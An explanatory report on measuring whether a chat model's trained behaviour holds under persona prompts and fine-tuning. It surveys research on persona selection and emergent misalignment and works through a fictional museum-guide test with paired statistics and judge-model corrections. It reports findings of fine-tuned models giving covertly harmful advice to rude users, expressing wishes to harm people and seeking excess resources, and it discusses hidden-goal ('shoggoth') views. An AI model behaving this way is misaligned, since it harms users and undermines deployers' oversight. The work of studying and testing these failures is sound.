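# Testing whether a language model's learned behaviour survives persona prompts and synthetic fine-tuning data

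## Why behaviour learned in one setting can fail in another

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

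Developers make a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a large body of books, articles, code and forum threads. This produces a base model, which continues whatever kind of text it is given, such as a recipe or a quarrel. In post-training, the developer uses dialogues between a user and an assistant to adjust the weights so that the assistant's replies become more helpful and less harmful. The default character that users then interact with is the Assistant persona.

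The word "persona" has no agreed definition in this field. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) usefully defines it as a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description can capture, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that someone can have a single persona even if their behaviour varies between situations. For example, they may write formally at work and casually to friends, but the way they respond to each situation stays the same.

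A company that deploys a chat model often wants something other than the default. A language-learning app, say, may want a grumpy Parisian waiter. The cheap way to get him is a system prompt, an instruction that stands before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A system prompt that tells the model to act as a given character is a persona prompt. (Some models have no separate place for one. Gemma-3-27B, an open model, is a case in point, so the experimenters in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) put the persona instruction at the head of the user's message.)

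The more expensive method is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the company collects prompts with the answers it wants and trains the model to reproduce those answers. It can update all the weights or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W in the network with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. Another model can write the answers, and text generated for this purpose is called synthetic data. Generating a few thousand examples of rude waiters is much easier than commissioning people to write them.

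A company that has a model play a rude waiter will probably still rely on behaviour the model learned as the Assistant. The waiter should be rude about a customer's accent but still careful about the customer's nut allergy.

### Two kinds of change

Researchers measure a behaviour by its elicitation rate, the share of sampled answers that show it. Mukherjee and colleagues define the rate for a given model and a given subject. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, who study how to remove a persona from a model, write the system prompt in as a separate argument. Put together, the two definitions give a function of three things:

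R(θ, c, D) is the probability that a model with weights θ and system prompt c shows the behaviour in its answer to a prompt drawn from the set D.

A tester estimates R by sampling many answers and having another language model, called the judge model, label each one. The claim that a model "gives unsafe advice 1% of the time" is incomplete unless the tester states all three of R's arguments. Each change a deployer might make alters a different argument.

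| What the deployer does | Rate the developer measured | Rate that now matters |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the model to new subjects | R(θ₀, c₀, D₀) | R(θ₀, c₀, D₁) |
| Adds a persona prompt | R(θ₀, c₀, D₀) | R(θ₀, c₁, D₀) |
| Fine-tunes the model | R(θ₀, c₀, D₀) | R(θ₁, c₀, D₀) |
| Fine-tunes, adds a persona prompt and finds new users | R(θ₀, c₀, D₀) | R(θ₁, c₁, D₁) |

New subjects and persona prompts are cases of distribution shift, meaning that the inputs differ from those used to establish or test the behaviour. The weights stay fixed, so the model responds to any given input as it did when the developer tested it, but the deployer is now using inputs that the developer may not have tried. Removing the persona prompt restores the behaviour's earlier rate, apart from sampling noise.

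That is somewhat reassuring, but the rate at c₁ can be high even when the rate at c₀ is low. Li and colleagues stress that post-training makes the Assistant the default persona without erasing the alternatives from the weights, so a persona that is nearly absent under the default prompt can be obvious under a prompt written to elicit it.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a rate that the developer measured at the original weights θ₀ may not hold for the model the deployer runs. Behaviour can change even on prompts the model used to pass, under the same system prompt. Fine-tuning usually brings a distribution shift as well, since customers seldom write prompts that look like the fine-tuning data. Prompts within the range that the data covers are in-domain, and the rest are out-of-domain.

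*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that a test with only polite users can miss harmful behaviour that a model learned in fine-tuning. The paper fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 synthetic short stories with only human characters, some asking for help and others giving it. In 100 of the stories, the person asking turns rude, and the helper starts to give subtly harmful advice while staying friendly in tone. The paper then tested the fine-tuned model in ordinary advice conversations on scenarios that were not in the stories. The user stayed polite in 720 conversations and became insulting midway in another 720. The model gave harmful advice in 0% of the polite conversations, the same as the original GPT-4.1. It gave harmful advice in 16% of the conversations with a rude user, compared with 0.3% for the original and 0.9% for a version fine-tuned only on harmless stories.

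The system prompt can also hide a change. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, on 8,000 stories with two types of character. When told not to do something, the helpful characters start talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The team also swapped the two quirks, in case bees were easier to learn. Without a system prompt, the fine-tuned model showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. When a system prompt asked for a dismissive persona, the dismissive characters' quirk became the more common one. The weights were the same in both cases. The model had learned both quirks, and the system prompt determined which one it showed more often.

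Suppose the developer found that the Assistant gives dangerous allergy advice in fewer than one answer in a hundred, and the makers of the language app want to claim the same for their waiter. The developer's test gives that claim some support. This report uses "transferred grounding" for the support that earlier training and tests give to a claim about behaviour when someone applies it to a changed deployment. The term is not established, and it has little to do with the two established senses of "grounding". Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the word for how words connect to things in the world, while engineers call an answer grounded when it is based on documents the system has looked up.

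### From role-play to persona selection

How far a persona prompt or fine-tuning dataset affects a model's other behaviours depends on how those behaviours are connected. They are not all separate habits, so a persona prompt about rudeness can affect more than rudeness, and fine-tuning on medical questions can affect more than medical answers. The most developed explanation starts from the idea that a language model plays characters.

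*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the best-known early account of language models as playing characters. It focuses on base models, which an engineer can turn into chat partners by putting a short description of the chatbot and some sample dialogue before the conversation. The most likely continuation is what someone who fits the description would say next, so the model plays that character. But the description is brief and the conversation keeps adding to it, so a user can lead the model, deliberately or accidentally, into a role its designers never intended.

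Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot's role-play to a game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object does not settle on one, but gives answers that fit its earlier answers. If it generates the final reveal again, it may name a different object that fits them equally well. In the same way, they argue, a chatbot does not play one fixed role, because the text so far is compatible with many characters and each new line rules some out. They describe this as "role-play all the way down", with no true self behind the characters.

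This account leaves out post-training, and commercial chat models go through a lot of it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to cover it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and they published the post in February 2026, noting that its ideas were not original to them. In their account, pretraining teaches the network to simulate many personas, because predicting a novel, a speech or a forum argument requires some model of the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant. The user still interacts with a character that the network simulates, though a much more closely specified one.

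On this account each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Given a prompt x and an answer y, one asks what sort of character would say y in reply to x, and training makes the Assistant more like that sort. In the language of probability:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

Some invented numbers show how fast this can move. Say the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is an honest programmer and not a saboteur, and that a saboteur is fifty times as likely to answer a coding request with insecure code. After one such example the odds are 99 to 50. After two they are 99 to 2,500, and the saboteur has a probability of about 96%. A saboteur also behaves differently when nobody has mentioned code. This is why the account predicts that traits move together: they came bundled in the people and characters of the pretraining text, and evidence for one trait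 of a character is evidence for its companions. (Marks and colleagues do not hold that training literally applies this rule. They consider the strict version, on which fine-tuning is nothing but such updating, somewhat too strong for the evidence.)

Part of the evidence for the persona account comes from odd fine-tuning results. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. Models trained to write insecure code expressed a wish to harm people. This is the best-known case of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples produces broad bad behaviour. The most telling result comes from a control experiment in which the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Training on the same code then no longer made the model broadly harmful. This is hard to explain if the model simply absorbs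 bad code, but the persona account predicts it, because writing insecure code on request is no sign of malice.

Still, these explanations came after the results, and the question "what sort of person would do this?" has more than one answer. Marks and colleagues list malice, subversion and sarcasm as things that insecure code might suggest. Their account indicates which traits might emerge but gives no rate for any of them.

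Evidence from inside the networks is less open to this complaint. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) derives a testable prediction that if post-training only selects, the pretrained model should already contain all the ingredients of the Assistant. Marks and colleagues cite several findings that support this. One is that the Assistant Axis, the direction in internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, also exists in base models. Another is that an internal feature that drives emergent misalignment in GPT-4o is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text.

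In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal directions that correspond to traits such as "evil" and "sycophantic" at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding one of these early directions to the finished chat model's activations made the model show more of the trait. This is good evidence that such traits come from pretraining rather than post-training, though the study covers four traits and models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

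### How much of behaviour the account explains

Marks and colleagues say they do not know how complete their account is. They set out a range of views, which differ on whether anything besides the simulated characters pursues goals. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. The router view falls in between: post-training adds a simple mechanism that picks which character to play, and its choices can serve a goal that no character has. Knowing the Assistant is enough to predict the product's behaviour under the operating-system view but not under the shoggoth view, where failures would come in unfamiliar settings that nobody had tested. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *The persona selection model*, adds that longer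 and heavier post-training may make future models less like characters.

In the post, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a pleasant task (heads) and a monstrous one (tails), and cut the message off just before the result. Since the model was supposed to predict the user's next word, it should have given the two results roughly equal probability, but it put 88% on heads and 1% on tails. Across 50 variants it leaned the same way, while its base model stayed near even. The Assistant's preference had affected predictions of text that the Assistant was not writing.

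Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on open models from three families. The lean toward the harmless task appeared in most of the chat models and was small or absent in the base models. Fine-tuning could reverse it. On a scale where 0 is a fair coin and positive values favour the harmless task, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored +0.08. Two LoRA adapters from other researchers, one trained on dangerous sports advice and the other on risky financial advice, lowered the score to −0.14 and −0.17 respectively, although their training data contained no coin flips and the user requests in it were ordinary. Scores shifted less in larger models and stayed positive in the two from the Qwen family.

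Nguyen offers two readings and does not choose between them. The Assistant may be a character whose traits leak into everything the network writes, or post-training may have changed the network itself, so that there is no longer a neutral simulator underneath. Traits that spread to the user's lines might also spread to a persona such as a waiter, so a persona prompt might remove less of the Assistant's behaviour than a deployer would fear. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports a result that hints at this. When a model played a pirate or a dragon and had to recognise its own writing, the result depended on how surprising the text was to that character compared with how surprising it was to the Assistant. But recognising a text is a very different task from refusing a dangerous request, and Nguyen did not test any character except the Assistant.

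The bees and crows are harder for the persona account to explain. On that account, training data changes the Assistant by showing what sort of character the Assistant is. The stories in *Story Imprinting* were about human beings and gave no direct evidence of the Assistant's character, and there is no familiar type of person who brings up bees when told not to do something. The quirk transferred anyway. A defender can reply that the Assistant took most from the characters it most resembled, which does look like a fact about personas. *Story Imprinting* suggests a looser explanation, in which the network learned to follow a certain internal state with a certain behaviour, and a chat with a helpful Assistant produces a similar enough state. If this is right, asking what sort of person would have written the fine-tuning data will identify some of the behaviours that transferred, but will miss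 any that did so only because a character in the data happened to have them.

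## Stating the behaviour and measuring it before anything changes

Neither explanation of how traits transfer predicts how often transfer happens, so a deployer who wants to rely on a behaviour has to measure it. "The model is honest" is too vague to measure. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) scored honesty partly by whether a model's stated confidence matched how often it was right. A deployer may care more about whether the model corrects a user who is wrong, and a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

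The running example from here on is fictional. A museum uses a chat model as a guide and relies on it to correct visitors' factual errors. If a visitor says that Rembrandt painted *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, the guide should reply that Vermeer did. The museum now wants the guide to talk like an old sea captain. Its claim has four parts:

- **Behaviour:** the reply makes clear that the visitor's claim is false and gives the right fact.
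- **Prompts:** false claims about the collection, of the kind that visitors make.
- **Rate required:** the captain corrects at least 85% of them.
- **Loss accepted:** the captain's rate is at most 5 percentage points below the default guide's.

In the previous section's notation, the last two parts are R(θ₀, c₁, D) ≥ 0.85 and R(θ₀, c₀, D) − R(θ₀, c₁, D) ≤ 0.05, where c₀ is the default system prompt and c₁ is the captain's. The museum needs both. A guide that fell from 99% to 86% would meet the first condition but make fourteen times as many mistakes, and a guide that fell from 62% to 60% would meet the second but be useless.

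The museum should choose these numbers before it sees any results. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, also uses 5 points as a reference for "no effect", but admits that the figure was not chosen before the measurements.

The test's starting assumption also matters. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) assume that the model's failure rate is at or above the tolerated level, and certify the model only if the data reject that assumption, so a model tested on too little data is not certified. If the museum instead assumed that the captain is no worse, it could pass almost any captain by asking three questions, because three answers would rarely be enough to reject the assumption.

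The claim should also state the settings used, such as whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can do so, on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful, and tested whether it would take more resources or access than its task needed. The model did about as well as a version trained only on correct advice when reasoning was on, but its rate of acceptable answers was 30 points lower when reasoning was off.

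### Self-reports are a poor baseline

A baseline from a personality questionnaire would take less work than one from hundreds of false claims about paintings. Han and colleagues tested whether such questionnaires predict what a model does. They gave 12 chat models two standard questionnaires, one on self-regulation and one on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They also gave the models tasks adapted from psychology experiments. To measure sycophancy, they asked each model for a judgement on a moral dilemma, asked again after stating a user's contrary opinion, and checked whether the model switched.

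Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The largest Qwen model was the only one that reliably did better than chance, with 82% of its links in the predicted direction.

Persona prompts widened the gap between self-reports and behaviour. Han and colleagues tested how well a model's scores predicted whether it had been given an agreeable persona. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that it had by about 50 (a logistic regression coefficient of 3.95). For sycophantic behaviour the coefficient was 0.03, which leaves the odds almost unchanged. This coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 depending on the wording of the persona prompt, so the effect on behaviour was small and inconsistent.

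The persona prompts used by Han and colleagues may have had too little detail. In *Stories of Your Life as Others*, Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026) object that these personas were single sentences, and that personality only weakly predicts behaviour on the chosen tasks, even in people. They wrote prompts of about 1,000 words from the real psychological profiles of 290 people. One model then played each person in a long interview about their life, and another estimated the person's traits from the transcript alone. The estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.75 on average. When people retake a similar questionnaire, their two sets of scores correlate at about 0.89.

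This is good evidence that a long prompt can put a detailed personality into a model's writing. But a life story is only the character's description of itself, and nobody in the interview tried to persuade the character of a false belief, so the result gives the museum no reason to skip the test. If a thousand-word biography gives the captain a stronger personality, it may also change more of the guide's behaviour.

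In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, some of the same researchers (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaced questions about broad traits with statements about the task itself, such as an intention to flip cards carefully in a particular card game. They tested 11 models on four tasks. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, self-report and behaviour correlated at 0.40, excluding an implicit bias test on which theory predicts a mismatch. Such questions predict people's behaviour about equally well. The models' answers to Big Five personality questions did not correlate with their behaviour.

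Museum visitors do not start their conversations with a questionnaire, so the museum needs self-reports that predict behaviour in a separate conversation. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy, which is close to what the museum cares about. It survived for implicit bias, which depends less on the immediate prompt. Persona prompts made the self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not make behaviour match them. The correlation also varied widely between models. Even within one conversation, it averaged +0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a deployer who trusted the second model's answers would have expected the opposite of what it tended to do.

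Consistent answers can also be mistaken for accurate ones. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, fine-tuned five models on essays by people with known Big Five profiles, after which the models' questionnaire answers varied less, by roughly 15% to 33%. The team also prompted the models for each of the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits and counted how many came out right on all five traits. No model managed more than 3, where guessing would get 1, and the model that got 3 did so before any fine-tuning. The fine-tuning would have looked successful if the team had checked only consistency or scored each trait separately.

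### Choosing questions and sampling answers

The museum therefore needs false claims and the guide's replies to them. Kaplan's procedure for writing test questions is useful here. Kaplan starts with "stems", single questions that each target one tendency, and has another model reword each stem six ways. Kaplan reviewed every stem against written criteria. One criterion is that no reasonable reviewer would dispute the right answer, which for the museum rules out paintings whose attribution scholars still argue about. Another is that a chat question must not ask for an action the model cannot take in a chat, such as sending an email.

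Kaplan also sorts replies into a few categories and counts only one as acceptable, so a hedge is a failure. The museum likewise has to decide how to score a reply like "Rembrandt, ye say? There's some would argue." It should also include some true claims in the test, because otherwise a guide that contradicted every claim would score 100%.

The rate of each behaviour needs to be measured separately. In a preliminary run over seven behaviours, Kaplan found that the overall score did not change, although two behaviours had clearly shifted. Kaplan wrote new questions for those two before measuring them again, because a behaviour picked for its large shift tends to show a smaller one the next time. For one of them, the measured drop was about 18 points in the first run and 12 with the new questions.

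How many questions are enough? Take the waiter from the language-learning app. Suppose a tester asks it 8 questions about nut allergies, 100 times each, and all 800 answers are safe. If the model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that the data leave plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

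p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 800 this gives 0.37%, which bounds the average failure rate on those 8 questions. Each question had only 100 answers, so the model could still fail on any one of them about 3% of the time. Customers will also ask other questions. As a sample of everything they might ask, the test has n = 8, and the same formula gives 31%. If the model failed on three in ten allergy questions, a random draw of eight would still miss all of the bad ones about one time in twenty.

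If the tester had instead asked 800 different questions once each and seen no failures, the 0.37% bound would apply to the average failure rate over all questions of that kind, provided the 800 were drawn from them at random. That is a strong assumption, because testers usually write their questions rather than sample them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger, unseen population, and the resulting error bars are reliable only to the extent that this assumption holds.

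Repeated answers do have a use when the tester cannot get more questions. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the model's own randomness:

Var(average score) = (variance between questions + variance within a question / K) / n

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of answers to each. Only the second part shrinks as K grows. In Miller's example, where the questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third compared with one, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

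Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how freely the software picks among likely tokens. The tester would then be measuring a different system from the one that visitors will use. At temperature zero, a model that gave the right answer 60% of the time may give it every time, and one that gave it 40% of the time may never give it.

### Comparing the captain with the default guide

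Suppose the museum puts 500 false claims to the model twice, once under each system prompt. With the default guide prompt, the model corrects 460 (92%). With the captain prompt, it corrects 405 (81%), a drop of 11 percentage points.

If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the standard error of the loss would be

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 500 + 0.81 × 0.19 / 500) ≈ 0.021

or 2.1 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 7 to 15 points. The whole interval lies above 5, so the captain fails the margin. It also misses the 85% floor, since the interval for its own rate runs from about 78% to 84%.

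But both guides answered the same 500 claims, and a claim that trips one will often trip the other. Paired analysis makes use of this by comparing the guides claim by claim. Say the answers fell out like this:

| | Captain corrects | Captain does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default guide corrects | 395 | 65 | 460 |
| Default guide does not | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 405 | 95 | 500 |

Each claim scores +1 if only the default guide corrected it, −1 if only the captain did, and 0 if both or neither did. The average is (65 − 10) / 500, again 11 points. The variance of these scores is 75/500 − 0.11² ≈ 0.138, and the standard error is √(0.138/500) ≈ 0.017. With the same answers, the interval narrows to about 8 to 14 points.

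The captain fails under either method, but in a closer case the result could depend on the method or be inconclusive. If the loss were 3 points and the guides differed on 50 claims, the paired interval would run from about 0 to 6 points. The museum could then neither pass the captain nor show that it had failed, and would need to test more claims.

Everything so far assumes that the 500 claims are unrelated. If the museum had written 50 claims and reworded each ten times, the answers to the ten wordings might nearly always agree. If they always did, the test would give no more information than 50 claims, and the paired interval would run from about 1 to 21 points, too wide to show whether the loss exceeds 5. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage. Kaplan avoids the problem by treating the stem as the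 unit, so the 180 questions on self-interest count as 30.

One way to check the whole measurement procedure is to run it twice on the same model, since the true difference between the runs is zero. Kaplan did this with every version of the models and every question. On self-interest, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as many as one would expect by chance. The museum can run the same check on its default guide, and should be wary of any loss no larger than the gap between the two runs.

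If the museum tries a captain, a pirate and a Victorian governess, it has more chances to find a difference by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends paired analysis to any number of models, with a correction for the number of comparisons. The same method would serve for several personas of one model. (How to write the persona prompts themselves is the subject of the next section.)

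### Checking the judge model

The calculation depends on the 1,000 replies being labelled correctly. In practice, a judge model labels most of them, and its mistakes introduce errors into the rates.

Overall agreement with human labels is a weak check, because it can hide a judge's poor accuracy on one kind of answer. Kaplan's judge agreed with reviewers 96% of the time on replies that took a clear position. The check covered 60 replies, all labelled by an AI assistant and 20 also labelled by Kaplan. On a published set of medical answers, the same judge passed every correct answer but caught only 77% of the harmful ones. It labelled 54% of the answers from one of Kaplan's fine-tuned models as harmful. If it missed harmful answers at the same rate there, the true figure was about 70%.

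Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general correction. Let q₁ be the share of good answers that the judge marks as good, and q₀ the share of bad answers that it marks as bad. If θ is the true rate of good answers, the judge will on average report

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀)

and the tester can recover the true rate as θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1). To estimate q₀ and q₁, people label a sample of the replies that the judge has also labelled.

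A judge's biases cancel only in part when it scores a model before and after a change, contrary to Kaplan's argument. A judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the values in Lee and colleagues' main illustration, would report the default guide's 92% as about 85% and the captain's 81% as about 79%. The constant, 1 − q₀, drops out of the difference, but the factor of 0.6 remains and shrinks the loss from 11 points to 6.6. A true loss of 8 points would be measured as 4.8 and fall below the margin.

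Even that assumes the judge makes the same mistakes in both conditions. A judge that handles plain prose well may miss a correction in the middle of a sea shanty. The human-labelled sample should therefore include enough of the captain's replies to estimate q₀ and q₁ separately for the captain.

The human-labelled sample also has to be large enough. In one of Lee and colleagues' cases, it took about 200 examples to bring the interval under 10 points, even with an unlimited number of judged answers. Feng and colleagues build the same uncertainty into their pass mark, which becomes stricter as the human-labelled sample shrinks. They also show that if the judge is poor enough, a tester does better using the human labels alone. Human labellers make mistakes too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the tester treats their labels as the truth, q₀ and q₁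 measure agreement with the labellers, errors included.

A different judge might give a different rate. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models score 141 replies to prompts from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements over particular replies for another 16.7%. Across Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small. Averaging over several judges helps, but collecting more replies does not fix the problem, since the same judge scores them all.

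Kaplan seems to have found the opposite, with the judge contributing only 2% to 16% of the variability. But Kaplan had one judge score the same replies twice, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. As *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains, repeating a judge with a fixed prompt measures its sampling noise but not the effect of the instruction's wording. It also doesn't measure the effect of the choice of judge. Kaplan also measured differences, where a judge's general strictness mostly cancels out, while Messing measured the rate itself. The museum's 85% floor is therefore more sensitive to the choice of judge than its 5-point margin.

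Some replies count as neither corrections nor failures to correct, for example because the model rambles, misreads the question or runs out of tokens before it answers. Rajput and colleagues dropped replies that did not follow the requested format, about 6% to 10% of the total. Kaplan counts unanswered questions and reports them next to the main rate, but found that the judge assigned replies to one of the ordinary categories even when the model had misunderstood the question.

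Leaving out incoherent answers can change the result. Suppose that 40 of the captain's 95 failures were nautical gibberish and that the default guide produced none. If the museum drops those 40, the captain has corrected 405 of 460 claims, or 88%, and the loss falls from 11 points to 4, which is inside the margin, even though 40 visitors still have their facts wrong. The museum should keep all 500 claims in the denominator and report that the captain corrected 81%, left 11% uncorrected and answered 8% incoherently. It should report the two kinds of failure separately because a prompt change that fixes gibberish may not fix agreement with visitors' mistakes, and vice versa.

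## Testing the model under a role-play system prompt

The museum's captain persona corrected 81% of visitors' false claims, compared with 92% for the default guide. That drop is reason enough not to use the captain in the galleries, but its cause is unclear. The captain's character may have lowered the rate, or any full-page system prompt might have had the same effect, since the captain's page replaced a prompt of only two lines. The museum needs a different character if the character caused the drop, and a shorter prompt if the length did.

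### Choosing the prompts to compare

The museum can distinguish between these explanations by testing the model on the same 500 claims under each of six system prompts. The museum and the correction rates here are invented.

| System prompt | Content | Claims corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing before the visitor's message | 93% |
| Default guide | Two lines about the job | 92% |
| Neutral | A page on opening hours and floor plans, with the length and layout of the captain's prompt | 90% |
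| Captain | The intended persona | 81% |
| Pirate | A near persona | 80% |
| Victorian governess | A distant persona | 89% |

Comparing the captain prompt with the neutral prompt isolates the effect of the character, because the two match in length, layout and position, and only the captain prompt describes a character. The character accounts for 9 of the 11 points. The other 2 are the difference between the default guide and the neutral prompt, so a longer prompt alone may have lowered the score. A tester who compared the captain prompt only with an empty prompt would attribute the whole 12-point difference to the character.

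The pirate did about as badly as the captain, and the governess almost matched the neutral prompt. The loss therefore seems to come from something that the captain and the pirate share, such as bluster or dialect. If the governess had also dropped to 81%, the museum would have reason to suspect role-play in general. (The one-point gaps mean nothing at this sample size.)

The museum's neutral prompt should not describe a person, even a moderate one. *MATE* (2025), a study of empathy in conversations between people and chat models, wrote all its personas from one template of 17 statements and made a neutral version by setting every rating to the middle of the scale. That version has exactly the same format as the other personas, but it still describes a character, someone born in 2000 who is moderate about everything.

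The captain's prompt probably also contains details irrelevant to the job, such as his name and the colour of his parrot. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that such details often made models worse at their tasks, including the largest models it tested. Testing a version of the prompt without these details would take little extra work.

### Wordings and longer conversations

Each persona prompt needs several wordings, because a result from one wording may not hold for another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how strongly 57 persona attributes, such as risk tolerance, shift a model's preference between two answers. They then used the effects measured under one wording to predict preferences under another. In all six models tested this way, re-estimating the effects for the new wording gave better predictions. Changing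 only the worked examples in the prompt often reduced accuracy less. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording.

Zhou and colleagues also warn that a high correlation can overstate how similarly a model behaves under two wordings. The patterns they fitted under different wordings correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, but most of that came from a shared average. Once they removed the average, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63.

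With three wordings of every prompt except the empty one, the museum has 16 versions and 8,000 replies to score. Suppose the model corrects 75%, 81% and 88% of the claims under the three sea-captain wordings. With that much variation, the museum can say little about how the model behaves under sea-captain prompts in general. It can still deploy the third wording if it first confirms the rate on new claims, since the best of three results tends to overstate the true rate. It should also repeat the test whenever someone edits the prompt.

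Visitors also have longer conversations with the model, and a single-turn test would miss any later increase or decrease in how often it corrects them. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews experiments in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and others in which they eventually returned to their default behaviour. One proposed explanation is that the system prompt has less influence as the conversation grows. A return to default behaviour might benefit the museum, since the default guide may correct visitors more often than the captain does.

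The length and subject of the conversation both matter. *ContextEcho* (2026) follows a programming-assistant persona in 23 models through a coding session of 1,242 turns. Most conversations during a museum visit will be shorter. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models' internal activity moved away from the Assistant persona in conversations about therapy or the nature of AI.

The museum could therefore make the same false claims at the first, fifth and tenth turns. The difficulty is deciding whether to script the visitor's turns in between or have a model write them. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, compared eight models with and without a persona over conversations of three to five turns, and had the same model play the user in both conditions. But a simulated user reacts to the replies, so the two conversations contain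 different questions after the first turn. Ji and colleagues therefore use the later turns to describe how conversations unfold, and claim a controlled comparison only for the opening prompts. A fixed script keeps the visitor's questions the same, but the visitor can't react to the captain. The script is better for judging the model against the pass mark, and the simulated visitor is better for finding unexpected behaviour.

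A drop at the tenth turn might also come from the amount of text. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which studies sycophancy, has a design that addresses this, though its system prompt describes the user and not the model. The study varies whether the profile is included and, independently, whether the test question comes at the start or after 32,000 tokens of conversation on an unrelated technical subject. The museum could do the same with the captain's prompt and a long chat about train timetables. If the chat reduces corrections more under the captain's prompt than under the neutral prompt, length and character each strengthen the other's effect.

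### Adopting a character and changing behaviour

If the captain had corrected 92% of the claims, the same share as the default guide, the habit of correcting people might have survived the persona, or the model might have ignored the persona prompt. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) addresses this ambiguity by giving a persona with a high or low appetite for risk two tasks. The persona should affect the choice between sales regions but not the choice between two phone case colours. Stable colour choices are a good sign only if the sales choices changed. The museum likewise has to score how much the guide sounds like a captain as well as how often he corrects people.

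Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Personascope*, built a panel of 30 test items that scores adoption and behaviour separately. GPT-4.1 serves as the judge model, and an item's score is the share of repeated runs in which the reply falls into a target category. An example of such a category is still claiming to be Voldemort after a request to step out of character. Two headline measures, each running from 0 to 1, draw on these scores:

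- **Persona-adoption depth** has five components. They cover how often the model identifies as the persona, how rarely it calls itself an AI, how rarely it admits to playing a part, how well the persona holds under pressure, and whether the persona or the assistant dominates when the model describes how the two are related.
- **Value drift** has six. Three concern harmful requests: the drop in refusals, the readiness to engage in character, and the erosion of refusals over a nine-turn conversation. Two count misaligned answers to sets of questions about values. The last records whether the model defends, in character, knowledge that the character could not have, such as Voldemort's command of Python.

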